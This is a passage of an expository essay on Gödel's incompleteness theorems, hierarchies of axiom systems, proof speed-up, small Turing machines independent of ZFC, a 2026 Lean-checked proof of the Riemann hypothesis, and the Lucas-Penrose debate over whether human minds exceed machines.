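If you put the quoted phrase after its own quotation, you get the whole sentence back. So the sentence amounts to the claim that it has no proof in T. Gödel did the same with numbers, and T can prove that G is equivalent to "G has no proof in T".

Suppose T proves G. That proof can be checked by calculation within T, so T also proves that G has a proof, and that statement is the negation of G. T is then inconsistent. So if T is consistent, G has no proof in T, and G is therefore true. If T is sound, it can't prove the negation of G either, because the negation is false.

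The second theorem follows because T can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove "If T is consistent, then G has no proof in T", and therefore "If T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, but we have just seen that it can't.

### A ladder of systems

Logicians write Con(T) for the statement that T is consistent. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, adding Con(T₀) as an axiom gives a system called T₁. This system proves Con(T₀), which T₀ can't, so a reasoner who works in T₁ is fundamentally stronger than one who works in T₀. Gödel's theorems also apply to T₁, so adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, and so on.

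If Peano arithmetic is sound, then so is every later system, because each new axiom is true. If you instead added the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the resulting system would still be consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it would not be sound.

Anyone who relies on Peano arithmetic presumably already believes it is consistent, so these steps add very little to what they accept. Larger steps need new ideas about what exists. The standard system for mathematics as a whole is ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. In ZFC you can collect all the whole numbers into one infinite set and show that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of it. Contradictory axioms can't all be true of anything, so ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

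Large cardinal axioms go further and assert that there are infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist. One of the weakest asserts that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that ZFC's ways of making bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. The sets built up below that size form a miniature universe in which every axiom of ZFC is true. So ZFC with this axiom added proves that ZFC is consistent.

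| System | What it adds | What it proves consistent |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ (Peano arithmetic) | Induction and basic arithmetic | Some weaker systems |
| T₁ | Con(T₀) | T₀ |
| ZFC | Infinite sets | T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on |
| ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal | A miniature universe of sets | ZFC |
| ZFC with two inaccessible cardinals | A larger universe containing the first | ZFC with one |

Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that logicians can construct pairs of systems that this kind of strength doesn't rank. But the known examples are artificial, and the systems that mathematicians actually use seem to form a single ladder. Walsh quotes three other logicians who say that people have called this "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Even set theories that contradict each other about infinite sets don't do so about whole numbers. A reasoner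 higher on the ladder therefore seems able to prove all the arithmetic that a lower one can, and more.

Adding an unprovable statement as an axiom doesn't always let a reasoner prove more about whole numbers. ZFC can't settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is bigger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about whole numbers. Two reasoners who made opposite choices would each prove something the other couldn't, but they would prove all the same theorems of arithmetic.

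### Climbing past infinity

You can combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest into one system, Tω. A program can still list the axioms of Tω, so Gödel's theorems apply again, and adding Con(Tω) gives a stronger system, Tω₊₁.

These new labels are ordinals, which number the places in a queue that can continue after infinitely many members. Suppose the even numbers line up first and then the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. If you count from zero, 4 is in place 2. The number 1 is the first with infinitely many numbers ahead of it, so its place is ω, and the place of 3 is ω + 1. If another endless queue joined behind the odd numbers, it would start at ω·2. After an endless series of endless queues you reach ω², and much later ω^ω. Ordinals go up forever, but any descent through them ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω has to land on a whole number, perhaps a million,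 and from there you have at most a million steps left.

In a 1939 paper based on his doctoral thesis, Turing studied systems that climb through the ordinals like this, which he called ordinal logics. He considered statements that every number passes some computable test, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (12 = 5 + 7). He proved that every true statement of this kind has a proof at position ω + 1. This looks like a way around Gödel, since ω + 1 is only one step past the first infinite position.

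Position ω + 1, however, has many versions. To state that Tω is consistent, you need a program that lists its axioms, and you can choose from many. A simpler example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a program prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic one at a time, and before each one it tests Goldbach's conjecture on another even number. If it ever finds an exception, it prints 0 = 1 as an axiom.

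If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this program prints exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If we add the axiom "The system that this program lists is consistent", we can prove the conjecture in two lines, because an exception would have put 0 = 1 on the list and made the system inconsistent. But nobody would have reason to trust the new axiom without already knowing that the conjecture was true. Turing's proof puts a similar trick into the program that lists Tω. He saw the problem himself, and Walsh quotes his verdict, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value".

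Turing guessed that a somewhat stronger kind of step would reach every truth of arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it doesn't, but that an even stronger one does. At each stage Feferman added, for every property that arithmetic can express, the axiom that any number the system proves to have the property does have it. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs of his result and works out how many stages are needed. For example, if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2) is true, it has a proof at some version of stage ω + 1. Feferman's own upper limit for all of arithmetic was ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

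No single path reaches everything. As Pakhomov and colleagues point out, if one did, a program could follow it and list the axioms of a consistent system that proved every true statement like Goldbach's conjecture. Gödel's first theorem rules that out. So every truth of arithmetic lies on some path of repeated strengthening, but no algorithm can pick out the right path for each one. A machine that strengthens its axioms by a fixed rule will always miss some truths, and so will a person who does the same. (J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that people aren't bound by any such rule.)

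### Scoring a reasoner by the ordinals it can name

Turing also considered measuring a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it. His own result undermines this measure, because every true statement of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture would have a depth of at most ω + 1. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proposes using ordinals to measure reasoners instead.

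Alexander names ordinals with computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints other programs names the smallest ordinal above all the ones they name. So a program that prints the program for 0 names 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. Each further jump takes a new idea about how to continue the pattern.

The reasoner is an imagined machine that has forever to think, draws every logical consequence of what it knows, and knows only true things. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can name, counting only names it knows are genuine. Alexander proves that if machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful, A's score is higher than B's. This is because A can write a program that runs B and prints every ordinal name B accepts. A knows that all these names are genuine, so the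 new program is a name for an ordinal above all of them.

Alexander uses this to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines. A designer that knows its creation's code, and knows that the creation is truthful, must have a higher score than its creation, and scores can't keep falling forever. He allows that two machines could avoid this by each writing half of a third machine's code and keeping that half secret from the other.

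The argument has little force against AI systems like Claude, because the people who train them can't vouch that everything the systems assert is true. The score also doesn't account for time. A person could outscore a machine and still need a century to find a proof that the machine finds in a day. A high score doesn't require much talent either. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is an ordinal called ε₀, and Alexander describes a machine that accepts it as an ordinal because its maths professor said so. The score measures something closer to fundamental strength than to everyday intelligence.

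### Stronger axioms can shorten proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced that a stronger system can also have enormously shorter proofs of theorems that the weaker system proves. An example is a statement S that amounts to "S has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^100 symbols".

Let S be the sentence "S has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10^100 symbols." If S had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could check it by calculation and so disprove S as well as prove it, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S is true. Peano arithmetic can then prove S by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of S. But since S is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic must have at least 10^100 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

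T₁ has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, so it can prove S by the short argument instead. That proof might fill a book if written out in full. If you replace 10^100 with 10^(10^100), the proof in T₁ hardly gets longer, while the shortest one in Peano arithmetic has at least 10^(10^100) symbols. Gödel showed more generally that no computable function limits how much shorter the proofs can get.

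So a fundamentally stronger reasoner can also be faster and more capable, even on theorems that its rival would eventually prove. Better hardware can't close this gap, because the weaker reasoner's proof would be too long to write down. S is an artificial example. The logician Harvey Friedman later found more natural ones about finite trees, but nobody knows whether stronger axioms would shorten proofs of famous conjectures this much.

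### The Riemann hypothesis as a program that never stops

The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, but it has an equivalent form that needs only fractions, exponentials and logarithms. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) · ln(H(n))

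for every n from 1 upwards. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H(12) is about 3.103, its exponential is about 22.27 and its logarithm is about 1.132, so the right-hand side is about 3.10 + 25.22 = 28.32. The inequality holds, but only just, because 12 has a lot of divisors for its size. For 13 it isn't close, since the divisors add up to 14 and the limit is about 31.

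You can turn this into a program that tests n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops if it finds an n that breaks the inequality. The program stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis had been false, somebody could in principle have proved that by running the program for long enough, and even Peano arithmetic could have verified the result. The risk was that it might be true but have no proof in the systems people use. Con(ZFC) is in this position if ZFC is consistent. It also has the same form, since a program can search through every proof in ZFC and stop if it finds one of 0 = 1.

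Researchers compete to build the smallest Turing machines that do these jobs. They measure size in states, which are roughly the rows in the machine's table of instructions, and allow the machine to write only 0s and 1s. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a 5,372-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis, using a different inequality that avoids exponentials and logarithms. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, soon reported a 744-state version made with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, Joseph Shunia reduced this to 120 states in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reached 95 in October, the smallest known by the end of that month.

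The smallest known machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle has 215 states. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits the machine to Vladimir Reshetnikov, who published it on 21 October 2026 and used Claude to formalise it. The record was 432 states at the start of that month, and ChatGPT helped with two of the steps in between.

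ZFC may be unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis even though 95 is less than 215, because 215 is only the smallest number people have managed so far, and much smaller machines may also be beyond ZFC. One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the number, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That looks very unlikely, but nobody can prove that it never happens. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, say it is speculative whether machines like this lie near the limits of what ZFC can prove. If one of them runs forever but ZFC can't prove it, a reasoner with stronger axioms might be able to.

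### Which axioms did the 2026 proof need?

Alpöge's proof relies on Lean's three standard axioms. One is a version of the axiom of choice. The other two are technical rules for when two statements count as equal and when Lean may treat equivalent objects as the same.

Lean is stronger than ZFC. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025) records that a project to formalise logic had used Lean to prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself can't prove if it is consistent. Lean gets its extra strength from an endless series of universes, each containing the one before. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic, as it then stood, is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. A proof is finite and can use only finitely many universes, so ZFC with some fixed number of inaccessible cardinals should be enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

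Anyone who accepts those axioms could in principle have found the same proof by exhaustive search. Many set theorists accept them, and so, in effect, does anyone who trusts Lean. So Alpöge and Claude didn't need to be fundamentally stronger than these people to find it.

For someone who accepts only ZFC, the Lean check doesn't prove that those axioms are enough, although they very probably are. Mathematicians often use universes only for convenience. For example, some of the work behind Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used them, and Colin McLarty later showed how to replace them with much weaker assumptions.

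Even if the new proof needs more than ZFC, it doesn't need much more. Maier reports that volunteers combined it with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, another limit on σ(n) that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break Robin's inequality, and Lean could show this by calculation. Lean would then prove both the inequality and its negation. So someone who accepts ZFC need only assume that Lean's logic is consistent to conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

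## Does Gödel's theorem place people above every machine?

Anyone who trusts a formal system can go one step beyond it by adding the axiom that it is consistent. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose think that people can outdo any machine in roughly this way, because a machine can't get outside its own system. If they are right, people are fundamentally stronger than every machine. (Gödel himself claimed only that either this is so or some mathematical questions will defeat people forever.)

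Most philosophers and logicians don't find the argument convincing, though *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) notes that they disagree about what is wrong with it. In a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), Lucas found this encouraging because each critic seemed to accept the steps that the others rejected. But their disagreement doesn't show that the argument is sound, because an argument can have more than one flaw.

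### Turing's replies

Alan Turing answered a version of the argument before Lucas or Penrose published theirs. In the 1930s he had accepted that mathematicians see by intuition that some unprovable formulas are correct. After the war he put more weight on mathematicians' mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes a 1947 talk in which he asked for "fair play" for machines. He argued that mathematicians blunder when they try new techniques, so we should allow machines occasional wrong answers too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said that theorems like Gödel's come close to proving exactly that, but they don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

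Three years later, Turing (1950) discussed what he called the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. He used his own theorem about computers, which is easier to picture than Gödel's. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions about what other machines will do. Somebody builds a machine D that asks M, "Will D ever say yes?", and then does the opposite. If M answers yes, D stays silent forever, and if M answers no, D says yes. M can avoid a mistake only by never answering. D then waits forever and never says yes, so the correct answer is no, and a person who knew that M never makes mistakes could have given it.

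Turing admitted that beating a machine this way gives people a feeling of superiority, but he didn't think it meant much. Nobody had proved that people are free from such limits, and people often give wrong answers too. A person who beats M has beaten only M. Another machine might answer the question about D correctly, and there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

### Lucas's argument

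Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, replied that beating one machine at a time is enough. His argument goes like this:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. You could write these down as axioms and rules, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. A machine that is a complete model of a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything.
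3. By Gödel's first theorem, such a machine can't prove its own Gödel sentence, which amounts to the claim that the machine can't prove it.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the machine isn't a complete model of the person's mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

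The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities, even in principle.

Lucas imagines a game against a mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine. The mechanist has to name a particular machine, and Lucas only has to beat that one. If the mechanist adds the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas starts again. The mechanist could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. The machine would then include every theory on the ladder T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but Lucas could still find a Gödel sentence for all of those theories combined.

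Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Lucas might eventually be unable to continue. No program can name all the ordinals that such a ladder needs, so climbing it will repeatedly require new ideas, which people may not always have. Lucas answered that the mechanist has to think up the new names, while Lucas himself only has to go one step further.

Lucas doesn't conclude that people are better at mathematics. He writes that the question is not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He calls the question the machine can't answer niggling, even trivial, and expects machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect. So even if his argument works, a machine could be faster and more capable than any mathematician. It would only fail to match a person with unlimited time to keep producing Gödel sentences.

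### What a Gödel sentence tells you

Most critics object to step 4, and a toy example shows why. Imagine a printer that works through a numbered list of sentences, printing some and skipping others according to its program. Most of them are correct sums such as "2 + 2 = 4", but two are about the printer:

- Sentence 7: The printer never prints sentence 7.
- Sentence 8: If the printer prints only true sentences, then sentence 7 is true.

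If the printer ever printed sentence 7, the sentence would be false. So a printer that prints only true sentences never prints sentence 7, which makes sentence 7 true. We seem to have recognized a truth that the printer can't print.

But suppose one printer prints everything on the list except sentence 7, and another prints everything on it. Sentence 7 is true of the first printer and false of the second. If you don't know which printer you have, you can't tell whether sentence 7 is true. Gödel's reasoning gives you only sentence 8, which both printers print.

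If a separate machine is told that the printer prints only true sentences, it can combine this with sentence 8 and conclude that sentence 7 is true, exactly as you would. The system T₁, which assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves Peano arithmetic's Gödel sentence in the same way.

In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that he could prove that if a machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent, and sometimes nobody knows. An example is the program that lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic but adds 0 = 1 if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Lucas can't see that its Gödel sentence is true unless he can prove the conjecture.

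In 1990 Lucas replied that he would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and can't be a model of a mind. If it can't, there is something it can't prove, so it must be consistent, and Lucas can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. He adds that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer hasn't done the necessary work. But Lucas then learns the crucial fact from the mechanist, as he admits, and not through his own mathematical ability. If the mechanist told a second machine the same thing, it could draw the same conclusion.

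No mechanical method can do what Lucas says he can do. Cheng sets out a proof by the logician Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose a method takes any consistent machine and returns a sentence that the machine can't prove. If the method is mechanical, somebody could build a machine K that proves every sentence the method returns. If those sentences were consistent, K would be too, and the method would return a sentence that K can't prove. But K proves every sentence the method returns, so the sentences must contradict one another.

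Gödel's method for constructing his sentence is mechanical, so it too must sometimes produce a false sentence. This happens when you apply it to an inconsistent machine, and no program can reliably tell which machines are inconsistent.

Lucas therefore has to say that his own method isn't mechanical. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Judson Webb had presented him with a dilemma. If he can describe his method exactly, a machine can follow it, and if he can't, he hasn't proved that it always works. Lucas answers that people have "got the hang of" beating each new machine, even though nobody can write a program for it. He admits that he can't prove this to a determined mechanist, but thinks that reasonable people will be confident of it. Their confidence wouldn't settle whether people have such a non-mechanical ability, which is the question he set out to answer.

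Lucas may face the same trap as the machine. C. H. Whiteley called his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a reply also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). Philosophers usually credit Whiteley with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he never asserts it and it is true, and other people can assert it without contradiction. The machine D would also work on Lucas. It could send him the question of whether D will ever say yes, then do the opposite of whatever he replied.

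J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas by arguing that he can see the trick in the sentence, and so recognise that it is true without asserting it. But if recognising a truth is different from asserting it, a machine might also recognise truths that, by Gödel's theorem, it can't prove.

### Which machine am I?

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, worked out in 1967 what Gödel's theorems do imply about people. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003), he assumes that everything he can prove is true, and shows that no machine W can meet all of these conditions:

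- Benacerraf can prove that W does basic arithmetic.
- Benacerraf can prove that he can prove everything W can.
- W can prove everything that Benacerraf can.

If W met all of them, Benacerraf could reason that W proves only truths and is therefore consistent. W could also prove its own consistency, because it can prove anything he can. By Gödel's second theorem, W would then be inconsistent, and so would Benacerraf.

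Benacerraf might still be a machine, but he concludes that if he is, his program may be so complicated that he can't find out which machine he is. One listener said this made psychology impossible. But Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that people might still discover their own program by studying their brains. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the evidence would come from outside the system.

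Lucas calls Benacerraf's position vacuous, because a mechanist who won't describe the machine has claimed nothing definite. But people often know that something exists without being able to identify it. In a room of 367 people, for example, you can be sure that at least two share a birthday without knowing which two.

Benacerraf also thinks winning the game against a mechanist wouldn't prove much, because the mechanist is only human and may be unable to think up machines as complicated as a mind.

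### "Suppose I am this system"

Penrose argues that if mathematicians were following an algorithm, they could recognise that it was sound. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he points out that mathematicians convince one another by breaking arguments into simple, obvious steps, and would never accept the authority of rules that nobody could understand. They could therefore check the algorithm's rules, conclude that it was sound, and go beyond it by recognising that its Gödel sentence is true. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) argues at greater length that no algorithm that mathematicians could know to be sound captures their reasoning.

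Chalmers accepts this last claim, but he sees no reason why mathematicians must be able to check their own algorithm. A program that simulated a whole brain wouldn't look like a neat set of axioms and rules. Logicians could convert it into one, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that obvious steps can come from an obscure process. Every step follows Lean's simple rules, but many of the ideas came from Claude, and nobody can read the billions of numbers inside Claude and check that they lead only to true conclusions.

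*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which doesn't require anyone to check the algorithm. Penrose presents it as a conversation between a person and a robot mathematician, which Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes as a summary of the 200 pages around it. Penrose (1996) gives a shorter version:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F contains all the methods of proof that people could ever use.
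2. I trust those methods, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F", which is true by assumption, I get a larger system F′ that is also sound.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. F′ has all of those resources, so it can prove the sentence after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

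This argument avoids Benacerraf's conclusion because I only have to suppose that I am F and see what follows, without finding out which system I am. If the argument works, it rules out every machine, including one that neuroscientists believed they had found in our brains.

Chalmers thinks this is much better than Penrose's other argument, and complains that most commentators missed it. But he blames the contradiction on step 2, where I am certain that my own methods are sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. The sentence "I am not certain of this sentence" shows how. If I were certain of it, it would be false. Since I am certain that I am never certain of anything false, I can conclude that I am not certain of the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so I have proved it and am certain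 of it after all. A mind with powers beyond any computer would run into the same contradiction.

Penrose replies that he can restrict the argument to claims that some particular program never stops. Gödel sentences are claims of this kind and the sentence about certainty isn't, so he can keep his argument while avoiding the paradox. He imagines a mind that announces only true claims of this kind. It could privately believe that everything it announces is true without contradicting itself.

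A mechanist can still ask whether my trust in my methods is one of those methods. If it isn't, step 4 fails, because I used something that F′ doesn't have. If it is, F′ can use it and the statement "I am F" to prove its own consistency, so F′ is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. A mechanist will therefore deny that people can *prove* their methods are sound, however much they trust them. People could still have good reasons for that trust, such as centuries of arithmetic without a contradiction.

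Cheng considers this the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind. Per Lindström judged it inconclusive in 2001. In 2003 Stewart Shapiro found that it seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence without restriction, and such notions are inconsistent in themselves. The usual restrictions either break Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Peter Koellner later built a consistent theory with notions of truth and provability broad enough to express the argument, but the argument failed in that theory too.

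### Do mistakes matter?

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman pointed out several technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. One of them concerned Gödel's theorem itself. Penrose had misunderstood how the Gödel sentence is related to a stronger form of consistency. He acknowledged this mistake, corrected it in later printings and said that his main arguments didn't depend on it.

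So even people who have thought about Gödel's theorem for decades make mistakes about it. These mistakes are a problem for Lucas and Penrose, because the theorem limits only consistent systems. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people can believe false ideas, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1998 that people can't prove their own consistency, and that human brains very probably run inconsistent algorithms.

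Lucas answers that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw something, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. Penrose similarly argues that mistakes don't matter as long as people can correct them. This is a fair description of how mathematicians behave. When Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's axioms at the start of the twentieth century, mathematicians looked for better axioms.

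But machines can correct their mistakes too. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a self-correcting machine, but it doesn't always. Consider a program that starts by guessing that every computer program runs forever. It then runs all of them, a few steps at a time, and whenever one stops, it withdraws the guess about that program. It eventually withdraws every false guess and keeps every true one. The guesses it keeps include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, written as a claim that a particular program never stops. No consistent formal system proves all of these truths, so the guesses the machine keeps don't form a formal system, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to them. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied machines like this in 1965.

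The guessing machine is no use as a mathematician because it can't tell which of its guesses it will later withdraw. It would have been right about the Riemann hypothesis from the day somebody switched it on, but nobody could have relied on its answer. People are much better at knowing when a question is settled, but they aren't infallible. Frege was confident in his axioms until Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in them. If Penrose ignores the mistakes that people eventually correct, he should do the same for machines. If he counts only the statements that people will never have to withdraw, he has to show that people can recognise those statements without fail.

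### Gödel's theorem and the machines of 2026

Current AI systems are the kind of machine that Turing described in 1947. They can prove famous theorems, but they also make mistakes, like those in the three proofs that OpenAI withdrew in October. No consistent formal system contains everything they assert, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what they can assert. It does apply if you count only the proofs that Lean accepts. If Lean's logic is consistent, neither Claude nor any person will ever produce a Lean proof of its consistency.

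Both can still argue for Lean's consistency in ordinary language. Benacerraf made a similar point about an imaginary machine called Maud. Gödel's theorem prevents Maud from proving her own Gödel sentence, but not from convincing herself that the sentence is true, as long as she doesn't count this as a proof.

The philosopher Theodor Nenu expects chatbots to undermine Lucas and Penrose's argument. He uses Peter Millican's Tutoring Test, in which an AI has to help people understand an advanced academic subject. Nenu argues that if a chatbot could teach people about Gödel's theorems and keep up with experts through long conversations, it would genuinely understand those theorems. He argues that it would then be clear that Lucas and Penrose relied on a sleight of hand, even if nobody could say exactly where.

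AI systems already do research in this area, and have helped to find small Turing machines whose behaviour ZFC can't settle. Passing Nenu's test would be good evidence that a machine can follow Gödel's reasoning as well as people can. But it wouldn't refute Lucas's argument, which only requires the machine to fail on one sentence, its own Gödel sentence. A chatbot could be an excellent tutor without proving that sentence. Penrose could also deny that the chatbot understood what it was teaching.

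The theorems that machines proved in 2026 don't refute Penrose either. He claims that mathematical understanding isn't a computation, and infers that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. His claim allows machines to prove hard theorems. Exhaustive search finds proofs without understanding them, and Penrose could say that a machine does the same whenever it proves a theorem from given axioms.

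For the same reason, his thesis doesn't put any particular human theorem beyond a machine's reach. If a mathematician proves a theorem, a machine given the same axioms, including any new ones, can find a proof too. Lucas accepts that everything a person achieves in a lifetime is finite, and that a machine could reproduce it afterwards. If humanity doesn't last forever, everything mathematicians will ever prove is also finite, so some program would print all of those theorems with their proofs, although nobody today could say which program.

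## What would a faithful simulation of human mathematicians settle?

A faithful simulation is a computer model that reproduces what particular people would do, including their mistakes. For example, a computer might model the brains of everyone in a mathematics department, together with their notes, blackboards and conversations, closely enough to write the papers they would have written. If you gave it an open problem, it would work on the problem as the department would. This would be a better way to match mathematicians than storing every theorem people will ever prove. A program that did that would also match them, but it would be no help with a new problem.

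Turing described the basic idea in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* A digital computer can stand in for any other calculating machine, because you can program it to calculate what the other machine would do and print the same answers. If brains are machines of this kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a modern version of this the emulation argument. Applied to mathematics, it goes like this:

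1. Mathematicians' brains obey the laws of physics, and so do their chalk and their colleagues.
2. The relevant physics is computable, which means that a computer with enough memory and time can calculate what those laws imply.
3. So some program would produce whatever the mathematicians would produce.
4. That program would prove every theorem they would prove.
5. So some computer is at least their equal.

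The argument shows only that the program exists. Turing compared writing it to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

### Does the brain do anything a computer can't calculate?

Someone could reject the first step by holding that a non-physical mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't think anyone has ruled it out.

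Penrose accepts the first step and rejects the second. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places, but anyone who measures its position finds it in only one. The standard theory gives the odds of each result and nothing more. Penrose thinks that gravity makes such combinations collapse on their own, after a time of roughly

t ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is a tiny constant from quantum theory and E is an energy that depends on how differently the two possibilities distribute mass. Larger objects have a larger E, so they collapse sooner. By the theory's figures, a combination on the scale of an atom could last 10 million years, while one involving an isolated kilogram would last 10⁻³⁷ seconds. Penrose's crucial claim is that the outcome is neither random nor something an algorithm could calculate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that brains make use of these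 collapses in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

Many physicists think a brain is too warm and wet for a quantum combination of states to last long enough. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that stray collisions would destroy such a combination in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues redid the calculation and got up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short for a neuron to fire. Penrose also has no equation that determines the outcome of a collapse, so nobody can check whether the outcome is computable. Even a non-computable process would help mathematicians only if it favoured true statements over false ones. The main reason to believe it does is Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which most logicians reject.

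Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same collapses. That device could match mathematicians, but it wouldn't be a computer in Turing's sense.

Ordinary quantum chance is less of a problem, because the simulation doesn't have to predict which of two ideas a mathematician will have. It can choose between them with the same odds. Turing mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's view that quantum uncertainty makes a brain impossible to predict, even in theory, and suggested using a roulette wheel or a supply of radium to make the random choices.

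Chance doesn't let anyone prove more in the long run, either. Suppose a mathematician will find a certain proof only if 20 coin tosses all go the right way. A computer with no source of randomness can simulate the mathematician under all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of tosses, and one of those simulations will produce the proof. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a general result of this kind, that any function a machine can compute by tossing fair coins can also be computed by an ordinary computer.

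The fourth step should be that the simulation is as likely to prove each theorem as the people are, which doesn't require it to be exact. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, and a computer can store only so many digits of it. The rounding errors would grow, as they do in a weather forecast, until the simulated mathematician was doing something quite different from the real one. But a weather model that gets next month's rain wrong can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a colleague's cough might have changed what the real mathematician thought of that day without making her any worse at mathematics.

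Mathematicians also get ideas from outside the department, for example from new papers and students' questions. For a fair comparison, the computer needs these too, and its owners could pass them on.

### How much of a brain has anyone copied?

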